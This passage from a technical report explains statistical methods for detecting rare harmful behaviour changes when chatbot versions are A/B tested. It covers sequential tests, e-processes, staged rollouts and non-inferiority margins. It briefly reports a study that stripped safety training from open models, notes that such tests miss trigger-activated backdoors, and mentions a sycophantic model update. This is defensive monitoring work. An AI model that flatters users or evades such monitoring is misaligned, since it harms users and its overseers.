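Suppose a behavior has 4 cases in the control arm and 12 in the treatment arm, a rate ratio of 3. The coin-flip test gives a p-value of 0.077, so the rise isn't significant even without a correction. If μ is 0 and τ is 0.3, as estimated from the other behaviors, w is about 0.21 and the estimated ratio shrinks to 1.26, with an 81% probability that the rate rose. If the other behaviors' rates rose by half on average, the estimate is 1.74 and the probability is 98%. With 100 and 300 cases, the estimate would stay near 2.6 even when μ is 0.

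*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) compares two models on three tasks, one of which had few questions. Resampling the raw scores gave an interval for the difference of −5.9 to +1.0 percentage points. Because this interval included zero, the comparison failed to detect a real difference. A hierarchical statistical model reduced the noise from the small task.

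Pooling fails when one behavior changes independently of the others. If a new version tripled delusion reinforcement and affected nothing else, shrinking the estimated ratio from 3 to 1.26 would hide most of the increase. A company should therefore pool only behaviors whose changes plausibly share a cause, and report the unpooled estimates too. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomized trial with five tasks, fitted both separate and pooled models.

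Sharing information about the labeling process carries less risk. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) uses the fact that measurements often share an automated scorer and a human labeling procedure. This can make the estimates more precise, and they remain valid even if the tasks have less in common than expected.

### What an alarm means

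A 5% significance level doesn't mean that 5% of alarms are false. That share also depends on how often updates cause harm. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, call the chance that a significant result is false the false positive risk. If π is the share of updates that leave a behavior unchanged and the others all raise it, the risk for an apparent rise is

0.025 × π / [0.025 × π + power × (1 − π)]

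A two-sided test at the 5% significance level falsely flags a rise in 2.5% of updates that don't change a behavior's rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 updates double the rate, the other 900 leave it unchanged, and the test has 80% power. On average, the test produces 80 true alarms and 900 × 0.025 = 22.5 false ones, so about 22% of the alarms are false. If only 10 of the updates double the rate, it produces 8 true alarms and about 25 false ones, so about 76% are false.

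| Share of updates that raise the behavior | 80% power | 20% power | Bonferroni for 20 behaviors, same sample (41% power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7% false | 23% false | 1% false |
| 10% | 22% false | 53% false | 3% false |
| 1% | 76% false | 93% false | 23% false |

Low power makes alarms less trustworthy because it reduces the number of true alarms but not the number of false ones. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a published website test in which 3 of 82 visitors to the old page and 12 of 75 visitors to the new one took the desired action. The p-value was 0.009, but the test had only about 3% power to detect a plausible improvement of 10%. Even if a third of such changes worked, 63% of statistically significant results would be false alarms.

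The same paper collects success rates of 8% to 33% from companies that run many A/B tests. At 80% power, the lowest rate implies a false positive risk of 26% and the highest implies 6%. No comparable figures exist for how often chatbot updates cause a particular harm, but a company can estimate its own. If 10% of its past updates triggered an alarm for a behavior and its tests had 80% power, the share of updates that were harmful is about (0.10 − 0.025)/(0.80 − 0.025), or 10%. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the assumed power, which depends on how large the harmful changes usually are.

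Kohavi and colleagues recommend repeating any test with a surprising result. The company should also weigh the probability that the change is real against the harm it would do. If 1% of updates double a dangerous behavior, an alarm from a test with 80% power raises the probability of a doubling from 1% to 24%. The alarm is still probably false, but for unsafe advice about self-harm, a 24% chance is enough to pause the rollout while people read the conversations.

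## Checking results while the test runs

If a new version starts giving unsafe advice about self-harm, the company will want to stop the test that day instead of waiting two weeks for the result. An ordinary test has a 5% false-alarm rate only if the company calculates the p-value once, at a time it fixed in advance. If the company checks the p-value at five evenly spaced times and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05, the rate rises to about 14%. Sequential tests require stronger evidence at each check to keep the false-alarm rate for the whole test at 5%.

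### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Each look is another opportunity for a significant result to occur by chance, and a company that stops at the first significant result does so before later data can shrink the gap again. If the five looks used separate data, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 23%, the same as for five independent behaviors. The actual figure is lower because each look includes the data from earlier ones. The chance of a false alarm rises with more looks, to about 19% for 10, 25% for 20 and 32% for 50.

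Checking results continuously against a fixed threshold can push the false-alarm rate arbitrarily close to 100% if the test runs long enough. Even when the two versions are identical, the measured gap between them, in standard errors, rises and falls as data arrive and will eventually cross any fixed threshold. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, note that continuous checking can more than double the false-alarm rate even with 10,000 observations.

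*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes developers at Netflix repeatedly applying tests that are valid only when used once. The resulting false alarms can send developers looking for faults that don't exist.

Checking early is slightly safer when the behavior is rare, because the coin-flip test can't produce a significant result, and so can't cause a false alarm, with fewer than six cases. From the sixth case on, repeated checks raise the risk of a false alarm as they do for any other metric.

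### A few planned looks

Group sequential tests, which come from clinical trials, allow a fixed number of looks and set a threshold for each. Stuart Pocock's version uses the same threshold at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's version starts with a very high threshold and lowers it at each look. With five looks, its threshold at look k is 2.04 × √(5/k) standard errors. Both versions keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

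| Look | Pocock threshold, in standard errors | O'Brien–Fleming threshold, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 (p = 0.016) | 4.56 (p = 0.000005) |
| 2 | 2.41 (p = 0.016) | 3.23 (p = 0.001) |
| 3 | 2.41 (p = 0.016) | 2.63 (p = 0.008) |
| 4 | 2.41 (p = 0.016) | 2.28 (p = 0.023) |
| 5 | 2.41 (p = 0.016) | 2.04 (p = 0.041) |

If the company uses the coin-flip test with these p-value thresholds, Pocock's rule lets it stop at the first look with seven cases in the treatment arm and none in the control arm. O'Brien–Fleming requires 19 against none. Few companies would want to keep exposing users to the new version after it had given 18 unsafe replies and the old one had given none.

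O'Brien–Fleming has a smaller maximum sample size than Pocock. A test with a single look needs 235,000 conversations per arm to have 80% power to detect a doubling from one in 10,000. With five looks, the maximum is 242,000 under O'Brien–Fleming and 289,000 under Pocock. If the rate does double, either test stops after about 190,000 on average. When the looks are mainly meant to catch severe harm early, Pocock is usually the better choice despite its larger maximum.

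Both designs assume equally spaced looks, but cases of a rare behavior arrive at irregular intervals. Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this in 1983 with alpha spending. The company chooses in advance how much of the 5% false-alarm chance it may use by the time it has a given fraction of the planned cases. It can then look at any time, as long as the results so far don't influence the timing, and it calculates each threshold from the amount allowed so far that earlier looks haven't used. A Pocock-like schedule allows 1.5 percentage points by the time a fifth of the cases have arrived and 3.1 points by halfway, compared with 0.001 and 0.6 points for an O'Brien–Fleming-like schedule.

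Spending plans usually assume that the data from earlier looks won't change, as *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* explains in the context of drug and vaccine monitoring. A chatbot company can easily violate this assumption, for example by counting a flagged conversation on Monday that a reviewer rejects on Wednesday. It should count only conversations whose review is complete.

### Wald's test, applied to the cases alone

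Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, updates after every observation. It compares two specific hypotheses using the likelihood ratio, the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other.

For a rare behavior, the company can ignore the harmless conversations and update the test only when a new case arrives. With equal arms, each case falls in the treatment arm with probability 1/2 if nothing has changed. If the rate has doubled, the treatment arm produces two cases for every one in the control arm, so the probability is 2/3. A treatment case therefore multiplies the likelihood ratio by (2/3)/(1/2) = 4/3, and a control case multiplies it by (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. Taking logarithms turns this into a running score that starts at zero:

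treatment case: add ln(4/3) = 0.288

control case: subtract 0.405, since ln(2/3) = −0.405

For a one-sided significance level of 5% and 80% power, Wald's limits are

raise the alarm at ln((1 − β)/α) = ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.77

stop for no change at ln(β/(1 − α)) = ln(0.20/0.95) = −1.56

Here is one invented run, in which T is a case in the treatment arm and C a case in the control arm.

| New cases, in order | Total in treatment | Total in control | Score |
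|---|---|---|---|
| T C T T C | 3 | 2 | 0.05 |
| C T T C T | 6 | 4 | 0.10 |
| T T C T T | 10 | 5 | 0.85 |
| T C T T T | 14 | 6 | 1.59 |
| C T T C T | 17 | 8 | 1.65 |
| T T C T T | 21 | 9 | 2.39 |
| C T T T | 24 | 10 | 2.85: alarm |

The score had barely moved after ten cases, and the alarm came at the 34th. The fastest possible alarm takes ten treatment cases in a row, while four control cases in a row are enough to end the test with a finding of no change.

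The average length of a test is roughly the average final score divided by the average change per case. If the rate has doubled, each case adds 2/3 × 0.288 − 1/3 × 0.405 = 0.057 on average. The score ends near 2.77 in 80% of tests and near −1.56 in the other 20%, which averages 1.91, so the test takes about 34 cases on average. The true average is slightly higher because the last case usually carries the score a little past the limit. A one-sided test with a single look and the same error rates needs about 56 cases. If the base rate is one in 10,000, 34 cases take about 112,000 conversations per arm and 56 take about 185,000.

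The table gives the same approximation for other changes in the rate.

| True rate ratio | Chance of an alarm | Average number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 5% | 23 |
| 1.41 | 36% | 37 |
| 2 | 80% | 34 |
| 3 | 96% | 23 |

The test takes longest on average when the rate rises by about 41%, because the score then has no tendency to move in either direction. Even then, it needs an average of well under 56 cases. A single test can run far longer, though, because Wald's method has no maximum sample size.

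*Empirical Bayes Multistage Testing for Large-Scale Experiments* (2022) notes that when both hypotheses are fully specified, the sequential probability ratio test needs no more observations on average than any other sequential test with the same error rates. It may not be the most efficient test if the rate of the behavior rises by an amount other than the one specified.

Counting only cases also protects the test from changes in traffic. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) recounts an example from Wald's 1947 book in which two guns are fired at a target at the same time in gusty wind. The chance of a hit varies from shot to shot, but the wind affects both guns equally, so the gun with more hits is still the better choice. Similarly, a news story that brings in more chatbot cases affects both arms equally.

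Because all of a user's cases fall in the same arm, the company should count only each user's first case. It should also count only cases that reviewers have confirmed. With the earlier example's classifier, which has 99.9% specificity, a doubling of the true rate from one in 10,000 raises the treatment arm's share of the flags from 50% to only 51.8%. Wald's test on unreviewed flags would then usually stop with a result of no change, and would detect the doubling only about 8% of the time.

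### Looking at any time

Wald's test requires the company to name one rate ratio in advance and follow the stopping rule. Johari and colleagues wanted a p-value that people could watch on a dashboard and act on whenever they liked. They call a p-value "always valid" if, when the versions don't differ, it has at most a 5% chance of being 0.05 or lower when the user stops the test, no matter how the user decides when to stop. The same must hold for every other significance level.

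A mixture of Wald's sequential tests gives a p-value that stays valid however often the results are checked. It averages the likelihood ratio over many possible effect sizes, giving more weight to the more plausible ones. The p-value is 1 divided by the largest average so far, so it reaches 5% when that average reaches 20.

Lindon and Malek apply this idea to counts. With equal arms, and equal weight on every possible share of cases in the treatment arm, the ratio after T treatment cases and C control cases is

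2^(T + C) × T! × C! / (T + C + 1)!

For the 24 treatment cases and 10 control cases in the invented run, this is 3.7, so the p-value is 0.27 and there is no alarm. If cases kept arriving in a ratio of exactly two to one, the alarm would come at 60 treatment cases and 30 control cases, whereas Wald's score would reach its limit after about 50 cases in total. The mixture takes longer because it allows for falls as well as rises, doesn't assume a particular rate ratio, and lets the company stop or continue at will.

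The choice of weights has little effect on how long a test runs. In simulations by Johari and colleagues, choosing weights for effects ten times too large or too small lengthened tests by less than 5% on average, and a 1,000-fold error doubled their length. A company can also set a maximum size for an always-valid test and declare the result inconclusive if the test reaches it.

E-processes generalize these methods. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets on whether each new case will come from the treatment or the control group, at odds that are fair if the two versions are the same. The gambler's wealth is an e-process, which means that if the versions are the same, its expected value never exceeds $1, whatever rule the gambler uses to stop. Wald's ratio is also an e-process, because each treatment case multiplies it by 4/3 and each control case by 2/3, and the average of the two is 1.

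Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how lucky the gambler can get:

chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α ≤ α

In a fair game, a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If the chance were higher, the gambler could plan to quit at $20 and would expect to end with more than $1, which is impossible. So a company can check the wealth after every case, raise the alarm at $20, and have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm however long the test runs. If it tests 20 behaviors and splits the 5% evenly among them, the threshold for each becomes $400.

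In the invented run, the wealth after 34 cases is (4/3)²⁴ × (2/3)¹⁰ = 17.3. This is above Wald's limit of 16 (whose logarithm is 2.77) but below 20, so the company would need one more treatment case to reach 20. Wald's limit can be lower because tests that stop with a finding of no change can't raise a false alarm later.

When the alternative hypothesis is correct, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio grows faster on average than that of any other e-process. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) prove this in *E-valuator* and use the ratio to monitor AI agents. Their method estimates the ratio from scores that a second system gives to an agent's steps, and stops tasks that seem bound to fail. On one dataset, stopping those tasks preserved up to 90% of the agent's original accuracy while using 80% of the tokens.

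The best method depends partly on how a company receives its data. Schultzberg and Ankargren's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* distinguishes data that arrive in batches from data that arrive continuously. If reviewers deliver confirmed cases once a day, a group sequential test with planned looks is a natural choice. An always-valid method suits a classifier that labels conversations as they happen, if its flags are accurate enough to use without review.

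### What vaccine monitoring adds

Vaccine regulators have the same problem as chatbot companies, because a serious side effect can be too rare to appear in trials but still affect many people once the product is in general use. The US Vaccine Safety Datalink analyzes health records weekly with a method called the maximized sequential probability ratio test. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, describe the version for counts. If μ is the number of cases expected so far at the normal rate and c is the number observed, the score whenever c is larger than μ is

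μ − c + c × ln(c/μ)

This is the logarithm of Wald's ratio, calculated for the rate increase that best fits the data, so nobody has to specify an increase in advance. Because choosing the best fit makes an alarm more likely, the threshold must be higher than Ville's inequality suggests. The threshold also depends on T, the expected number of cases at which monitoring ends. For T = 20 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, it is 3.63. A single case can then raise the alarm if it occurs when fewer than 0.01 cases were expected.

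Kulldorff and Silva calculated what happens if the test must wait for a minimum number of cases. The table shows their results for T = 20. The last two columns give the average number of expected cases by the time of the alarm, which measures how long detection takes.

| Minimum cases before an alarm | Power to detect a doubling | Time to alarm if the rate doubles | Time to alarm if it quadruples |
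|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 6.96 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 93.6% | 6.62 | 1.37 |
| 6 | 94.8% | 6.57 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 95.7% | 6.96 | 2.51 |

Requiring at least three cases before raising an alarm improves both power and speed, because ruling out alarms after one or two cases allows a lower threshold afterward. Kulldorff and Silva recommend a minimum of three to six cases. For a chatbot behavior with a base rate of five in 100,000 turns, T = 20 corresponds to 400,000 turns with the new version. With a minimum of three cases, an alarm would come after about 132,000 turns on average if the new version doubled the rate.

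Waiting for cases is different from delaying the analysis. Silva and Kulldorff compared continuous and group sequential methods and concluded that safety monitors should obtain data as often as possible and test them whenever they arrive.

In a trial on insurance records covering about eight million people, the method detected four of five known drug risks and raised no alarm for two negative-control drugs, according to *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*. More recently, *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* used the method in monthly checks that compared the rates of medical events after vaccination with background rates.

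The weak point is the expected count, which often comes from historical data. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early test of the US system on two types of whooping cough vaccine. The older type seemed to carry a lower risk of seizures than its replacement, which contradicted earlier studies. Recorded seizure rates had been changing strongly, probably because data collection had improved. Because rates of chatbot behavior also drift, a company should use the version of the maximized test that compares two arms running at the same time. That version uses the probability that each case falls in the treatment arm.

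### How Netflix monitors software rollouts

Before releasing new software to everyone, Netflix runs a canary test, in which a small random group of users gets the software and is compared with a control group. Lindon and colleagues describe one sequential test that took about 11 seconds to detect a bug that prevented playback, and another that took about 65 seconds to detect an increase in the delay before a title starts. Tests with a single planned look would have taken 30 minutes or longer.

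These tests compare the entire distribution of a metric between the arms, because a change can make the longest delays much worse without affecting the average. They also end when the data show that any difference is smaller than a tolerance the developer chose. For error counts, they compare the times between successive errors, assuming that those times follow the same distribution throughout the test. Lindon and colleagues warn that this assumption is less safe when errors are rare, because the test must run longer and usage patterns may change in that time.

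Lindon and Malek's count-based test doesn't need that assumption. In a canary test at a streaming company, it compared how many titles had started successfully in each arm and took less than a second to detect a bug that affected about 60% of devices.

*Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (Lindon and Kallus, 2024) uses an e-process for the same kind of comparison. The method also gives confidence limits, valid at all times, for the expected number of events in each arm and for the difference between them. In the paper's example, an update intended to speed up playback made it crash, and the method almost immediately detected the resulting rise in customer support calls. A large streaming company uses the method to monitor all its active A/B tests.

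The same methods would take much longer to detect changes in rare chatbot behaviors. A streaming service records successful starts constantly, so it collects a lot of evidence within a minute. If a chatbot has one million conversations a day and a behavior occurs in one of every 100,000, the test has only about ten cases a day to compare.

### Detecting a changed language model with a few hundred prompts

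*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) applies an e-process to language models. The test could help a company check whether further training changed a model's behavior in unintended ways, or a regulator check that a deployed model still behaves like the version it certified. It needs only the models' replies.

The test gives the same prompt to the original model and the current one, and an automated scorer rates each reply from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. Call the original model's score b and the current model's score b′. A small neural network, φ, converts each score into a number between −1/2 and 1/2. The gambler's wealth is then multiplied by the betting score:

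[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / e^ε

The test reports a change when the wealth reaches 20. After each batch of prompts, the researchers retrain φ on all the data so far to make the wealth grow as fast as possible. The bet stays fair because they score each batch with a φ trained only on earlier batches. If the models behave identically, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, so with ε = 0 the expected betting score is 1.

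The tolerance, ε, allows for changes too small to matter. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two models as the largest average gap between φ(b) and φ(b′) that any permitted network could produce. The test divides the score of each bet by e^ε. If the distance is at most ε, the expected betting score is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never above 1, so the gambler can't expect to profit.

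For the main experiment, the researchers removed the safety training from three models, Llama 3 (8B), Gemma (7B) and Mistral (7B), by fine-tuning them on 50,000 unsafe answers. They saved ten versions of each model during fine-tuning and compared each version with the original on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for measuring toxic language. With no tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least changed versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time. It needed fewer prompts, often only hundreds, to detect more heavily changed versions. When both sets of replies came from the same model, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models.

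The researchers then trained Llama 3 on five groups of tasks that weren't meant to change its toxicity, such as translation and turning code into text, but average toxicity still rose. The most toxic version was trained on a group that included code, stereotype detection and altering sentences. It was more toxic than a version that other developers had deliberately made less likely to refuse requests.

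To set a strict tolerance, the researchers measured how far Llama 3's behavior shifted when they changed only its sampling settings, such as the randomness of its replies, and got a distance of 0.0038. With that tolerance and 4,000 prompts, the test detected all five retrained models every time. With higher tolerances, it detected them less often, as intended. For one model, the test raised an alarm in 3 of 24 runs at two settings where the tolerance should have covered the change. This could be chance, or the distance estimates could be wrong. The estimates for some heavily changed models kept rising as the researchers added data, so choosing a tolerance isn't easy.

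Detecting rare behaviors in ordinary traffic takes more prompts than this. Richter and colleagues used prompts that invite toxic replies, gave every reply a graded score, and tested models whose toxicity had shifted broadly, so almost every prompt provided some evidence. If a behavior occurs in five of every 100,000 replies, nearly every pair of replies scores 0 and 0. With the tolerance set to zero, such a pair gives a betting score of 1, which leaves the wealth unchanged.

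A single pair of replies can't double the wealth, because φ stays between −1/2 and 1/2, so reaching 20 takes at least five prompts on which only the current model behaves badly. If the rate doubled to ten in 100,000, the current model would need about 50,000 ordinary prompts to produce five bad replies. Even that would rarely be enough, since the original model would produce some too. With the bets of 4/3 and 2/3 from Wald's test, the wealth would reach 20 after about 53 bad replies, or 350,000 prompts, if the current model produced two for every one from the original.

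Any useful tolerance would make it impossible to detect a change this small. In this example, the models' rates differ by 0.00005, and the distance between the models is even less. A tolerance of 0.0038 is more than 75 times that difference, so the test would treat the doubling as acceptable. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test isn't designed for highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that affects a model only when a particular trigger appears.

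### Stopping early for harm but not for benefit

A company can apply a sequential rule only to harm and wait until the planned end to judge whether the new version is better. Keeping a harmful version running hurts more users, whereas delaying an improvement by a week usually does little harm. Even when users clearly prefer the new version early on, there is reason to continue the test, because the first days may not represent the whole week and may include too few cases to reveal rare harms.

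Under the asymmetric rule, the company can still use the full significance level when it tests for benefit in the final comparison. Stopping for harm can only prevent the company from declaring a benefit later, so it can't add false claims of improvement.

A company may want to drop Wald's lower limit, at which the test stops and concludes that nothing changed. The test reaches that limit if the first four cases all fall in the control arm, but the planned A/B test would continue anyway and could provide more evidence. Without the lower limit, the company should raise the alarm at a wealth of 20 instead of 16.

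Checking results repeatedly requires a larger maximum sample. If the base rate is known, a single one-sided test needs about 8.5 expected cases to detect a doubling with 80% power. In Kulldorff and Silva's calculations, a continuous test that waits for ten observed cases needs a maximum of 10 expected cases, but when it detects the doubling, it takes about 5 expected cases on average. They consider the maximum the least important measure in vaccine monitoring, because an established system can run for a few more months at little cost, while an alarm a few weeks earlier may spare many people. A chatbot company also has plentiful traffic, but it must pay for the extra review.

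Early stopping also exaggerates the estimated harm, because a test stops when the count in the treatment arm happens to be high. In the invented run, the alarm came at 24 cases against 10, a ratio of 2.4, though the true ratio could have been 2. An alarm is still a good reason to withdraw the version.

### Staged rollouts

In a staged rollout, a company might give the new version to 1% of users, then 10%, then half, expanding only if the test has raised no alarm. The betting method works at every stage. If a share w of the traffic gets the new version, the bet for a doubling multiplies the wealth by 2/(1 + w) for a treatment case and by 1/(1 + w) for a control case. At w = 1/2, these factors are 4/3 and 2/3. At w = 1%, a treatment case almost doubles the wealth, while a control case reduces it by about 1%.

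Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day and the new version doubles the rate of a behavior from one in 10,000 conversations to two. The table shows when the wealth would reach 20 if cases arrived exactly at their expected rates. The last column assumes reviewers take a day to confirm each case.

| Share on the new version | Time to alarm | Conversations with the new version by then | Extra bad conversations | Extra bad conversations with a one-day delay |
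|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.9 days | 79,000 | 8 | 9 |
| 5% | 40 hours | 83,000 | 8 | 13 |
| 10% | 21 hours | 89,000 | 9 | 19 |
| 50% | 8.5 hours | 176,000 | 18 | 68 |

Sending a smaller share of traffic to the new version delays the alarm but exposes fewer people to harm. The reduction in exposure exceeds the earlier limit of one-third because the sample-size formula sets its threshold using the greater scatter of the doubled rate. The advantage grows when labels arrive late, since the new version keeps receiving its full share of traffic while reviewers work.

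The 1% stage is best at detecting large increases. If the new version made the behavior ten times as common, the alarm would come after about half a day and about five bad conversations. Smaller increases may be detectable only at later stages, so the company should keep monitoring after each expansion. A slower rollout of OpenAI's sycophantic update in April 2025 would have limited users' exposure, but no sequential test could have raised an alarm about the sycophancy because OpenAI wasn't counting it.

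Adding up the counts from all the stages can make two identical versions look different. Suppose 1% of traffic gets the new version in the first week and 50% in the second, and a news story doubles the rate for both versions in the second week, from 10 to 20 per 100,000. Most of the new version's conversations then come from the second week, while the old version also has nearly all of the first week's. The combined rates are 19.8 per 100,000 for the new version and 13.4 for the old, so the new version seems almost 50% worse. The company can avoid this error by betting on each case at the odds for the current stage, and it can carry the wealth over from one stage to the next.

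## What a test that finds no difference can rule out

A company has tested a new version on 100,000 conversations per arm, each from a different user. Reviewers confirmed 10 cases of a dangerous behavior in the control arm and 13 in the treatment arm. The coin-flip test gives a p-value of 0.68, but these counts are also compatible with a version that nearly triples the rate, so the company can't conclude that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one.

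### What 10 cases against 13 leave open

The test was never likely to find even a large rise. If the base rate is one in 10,000 and the new version doubles it, the true difference is 0.0001, and its standard error is

√[ (0.0001 + 0.0002) / 100,000 ] = 0.000055

The true difference is therefore 1.83 standard errors, and a measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. That happens about 45% of the time. The stricter coin-flip test would detect the doubling just over a third of the time.

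Once the counts are in, a confidence interval is more useful than the power, because it uses the data. The calculation takes the logarithm of the rate ratio, which follows a bell curve more closely than the ratio itself:

rate ratio = 13/10 = 1.3, and ln(1.3) = 0.262

standard error = √(1/10 + 1/13) = 0.421

95% interval for the logarithm = 0.262 ± 1.96 × 0.421, or −0.562 to 1.087

95% interval for the ratio = e^(−0.562) to e^(1.087), or about 0.6 to 3.0

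An exact interval based on the coin-flip test is a little wider, from 0.5 to 3.3. If the chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, the old version produces about 10,000 cases daily, and the new version might produce anywhere from 4,000 fewer to 20,000 more.

Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, criticized doctors for calling trials that found no difference "negative". One trial compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although the researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but the confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

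According to *Neutral Is Not Free* (Alcain, Kang and colleagues, 2026), most experimentation platforms treat a change that is meant to have no effect as safe to launch if the confidence interval for its effect contains zero. This is a mistake, because the rule is easier to pass with less data. With 10,000 conversations per arm, a change passes if the behavior occurs once in the control arm and three times in the treatment arm, although the confidence interval extends to a rate 29 times as high. With ten million conversations per arm, a change fails if there are 1,000 cases in the control arm and 1,100 in the treatment arm, although the data rule out a rise of more than 20%.

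In the small test in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration*, the new assistant offered far fewer escalations, which could have meant that people who needed a human no longer reached one. The share handed to a human was 8.56% in the control arm and 8.20% in the treatment arm, and the paper treats this small difference as evidence against that worry. If these are shares of the roughly 1,300 users in each arm, the 95% interval runs from a fall of 2.5 percentage points to a rise of 1.7, so the test can't rule out a loss of more than a quarter of the handoffs.

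### Making the new version show that it is no worse

In a non-inferiority test, the company must show that the new version is not unacceptably worse than the old one, rather than assume so because no difference was found. It sets a margin in advance, the largest rise it would tolerate, and the new version passes only if the whole 95% interval for the rate ratio lies below that margin. If the true ratio equals the margin, the new version passes 2.5% of the time. With 10 cases in the old version and 13 in the new, the interval extends to 3.0, so the new version would fail at a margin of 1.5 or 2.

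The sample size follows from the standard error of the log ratio. If the two versions are equally safe and each arm expects E cases, that standard error is √(2/E). For 80% power, the logarithm of the margin has to be 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors above zero:

ln(margin) = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/E)

E = 2 × 7.85 / [ln(margin)]²

For a margin of 1.5, E is 15.7/0.164, or about 95 cases per arm. At a base rate of one in 10,000, that takes 955,000 conversations per arm.

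| Margin for the rate ratio | Expected cases per arm | Conversations per arm at one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 130,000 |
| 2 | 33 | 327,000 |
| 1.8 | 45 | 454,000 |
| 1.5 | 95 | 955,000 |
| 1.3 | 228 | 2.3 million |
| 1.1 | 1,728 | 17 million |

A new version that is slightly worse than the old one needs a much larger test to pass than one that is safer. If the new version's true rate of the behavior is 1.2 times the old version's, showing that the ratio is below 1.5 takes 2.9 million conversations per arm. If the true ratio is 0.8, about 450,000 per arm are enough.

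Alcain and colleagues report that teams often abandon non-inferiority tests because of the sample size they require. But Schultzberg writes in *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* that almost all teams at Spotify use them within a year of starting to experiment. The kind of metric probably explains much of the difference. A music service can measure listening time for every user, while a chatbot company may have to wait for a one-in-10,000 event.

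Non-inferiority tests are also more vulnerable to bad labels. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that insensitive measurement makes two treatments look more alike than they are. This can make an ordinary test miss a real effect and a non-inferiority test falsely indicate safety. With 955,000 conversations per arm, the earlier example's classifier, which has 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, would flag about 1,031 in the control arm. If the new version doubled the true rate, it would flag about 1,108 in the treatment arm. The upper end of the interval for the ratio of flags would be 1.17, so the new version would almost always pass at a margin of 1.5. Having reviewers confirm the flags prevents this.

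A very large test can find that a version is significantly worse but still within the margin. If the old version produces 1,000 cases and the new one 1,100, the interval for the ratio runs from 1.01 to 1.20. Spotify's additional tests for deterioration would detect this, and Schultzberg and colleagues see them as protection against unnecessarily large margins.

### Choosing a margin for a severe harm

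The European Medicines Agency wants researchers to set the margin for a drug's safety before the trial, based on what increase in risk is acceptable. If no feasible trial could meet a defensible margin for effectiveness, the agency says in its draft that researchers should admit this rather than pick a margin they can meet. It also rarely accepts a switch to a non-inferiority test after an ordinary test has failed, because researchers could choose the margin to fit the data.

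*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a paper on what language models can report about their own computation, avoids choosing a margin in advance. It reports the tightest margin that the data support, using a one-sided 5% level. For 10 cases with the old version and 13 with the new, that margin is 2.6, so the company could report that it has ruled out a rise to more than 2.6 times the old rate. This is an honest summary, but someone still has to decide, after seeing the result, whether 2.6 is good enough.

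The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) set explicit margins for harm from new diabetes drugs. It asked companies to show, before approval, that the upper end of the 95% interval for the ratio of heart attacks, strokes and similar events was below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. Under the guidance, an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the interval ended below 1.8. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2020), none of the trials that followed found a higher risk of heart attacks and other events caused by blocked blood flow, and some found a lower one. The FDA then withdrew the guidance. A chatbot company could similarly set a loose margin for a limited rollout and a strict one for a full launch.

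A margin of 1.5 can allow many more harmful conversations. If a chatbot gives unsafe self-harm advice in five of 100,000 conversations and has 100 million conversations a day, a 50% rise means 2,500 more bad conversations daily. A company willing to accept only 100 more would need a margin of 1.02. Testing that margin takes 800 million conversations in each of the two arms, or 16 days of the chatbot's entire traffic. For the worst harms, then, even the largest chatbots can have too little traffic to test a defensible margin.

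Relative and absolute margins can lead to opposite decisions. An absolute margin of five extra cases per 100,000 conversations equals a relative margin of 1.5 when the base rate is one in 10,000. The same absolute margin allows a sixfold increase when the base rate is one in 100,000, but only a 5% increase when it is one in 1,000. The base rate also determines which margin requires more conversations. At one in 1,000, the relative margin of 1.5 requires about 95,000 conversations per arm and the absolute margin 6.3 million. At one in 100,000, the relative margin requires 9.5 million per arm, while the absolute margin requires only about 120,000 in the treatment arm if the company already knows the old rate.

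The absolute margin limits how many additional people the change can harm, so it suits decisions about total harm. But a sixfold rise in a very rare behavior may be the first sign that training has gone wrong, and a test with a relative margin would detect it. A company therefore has reason to set both margins for severe harms.

Small increases can also add up over many releases. If ten releases in a row each raise a rate by 10%, each could pass a test with a margin of 1.5, but the rate would end up 2.6 times as high. Comparing every release with the same older version prevents this, as long as some users stay on that version as a control.

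### Using the record of earlier releases

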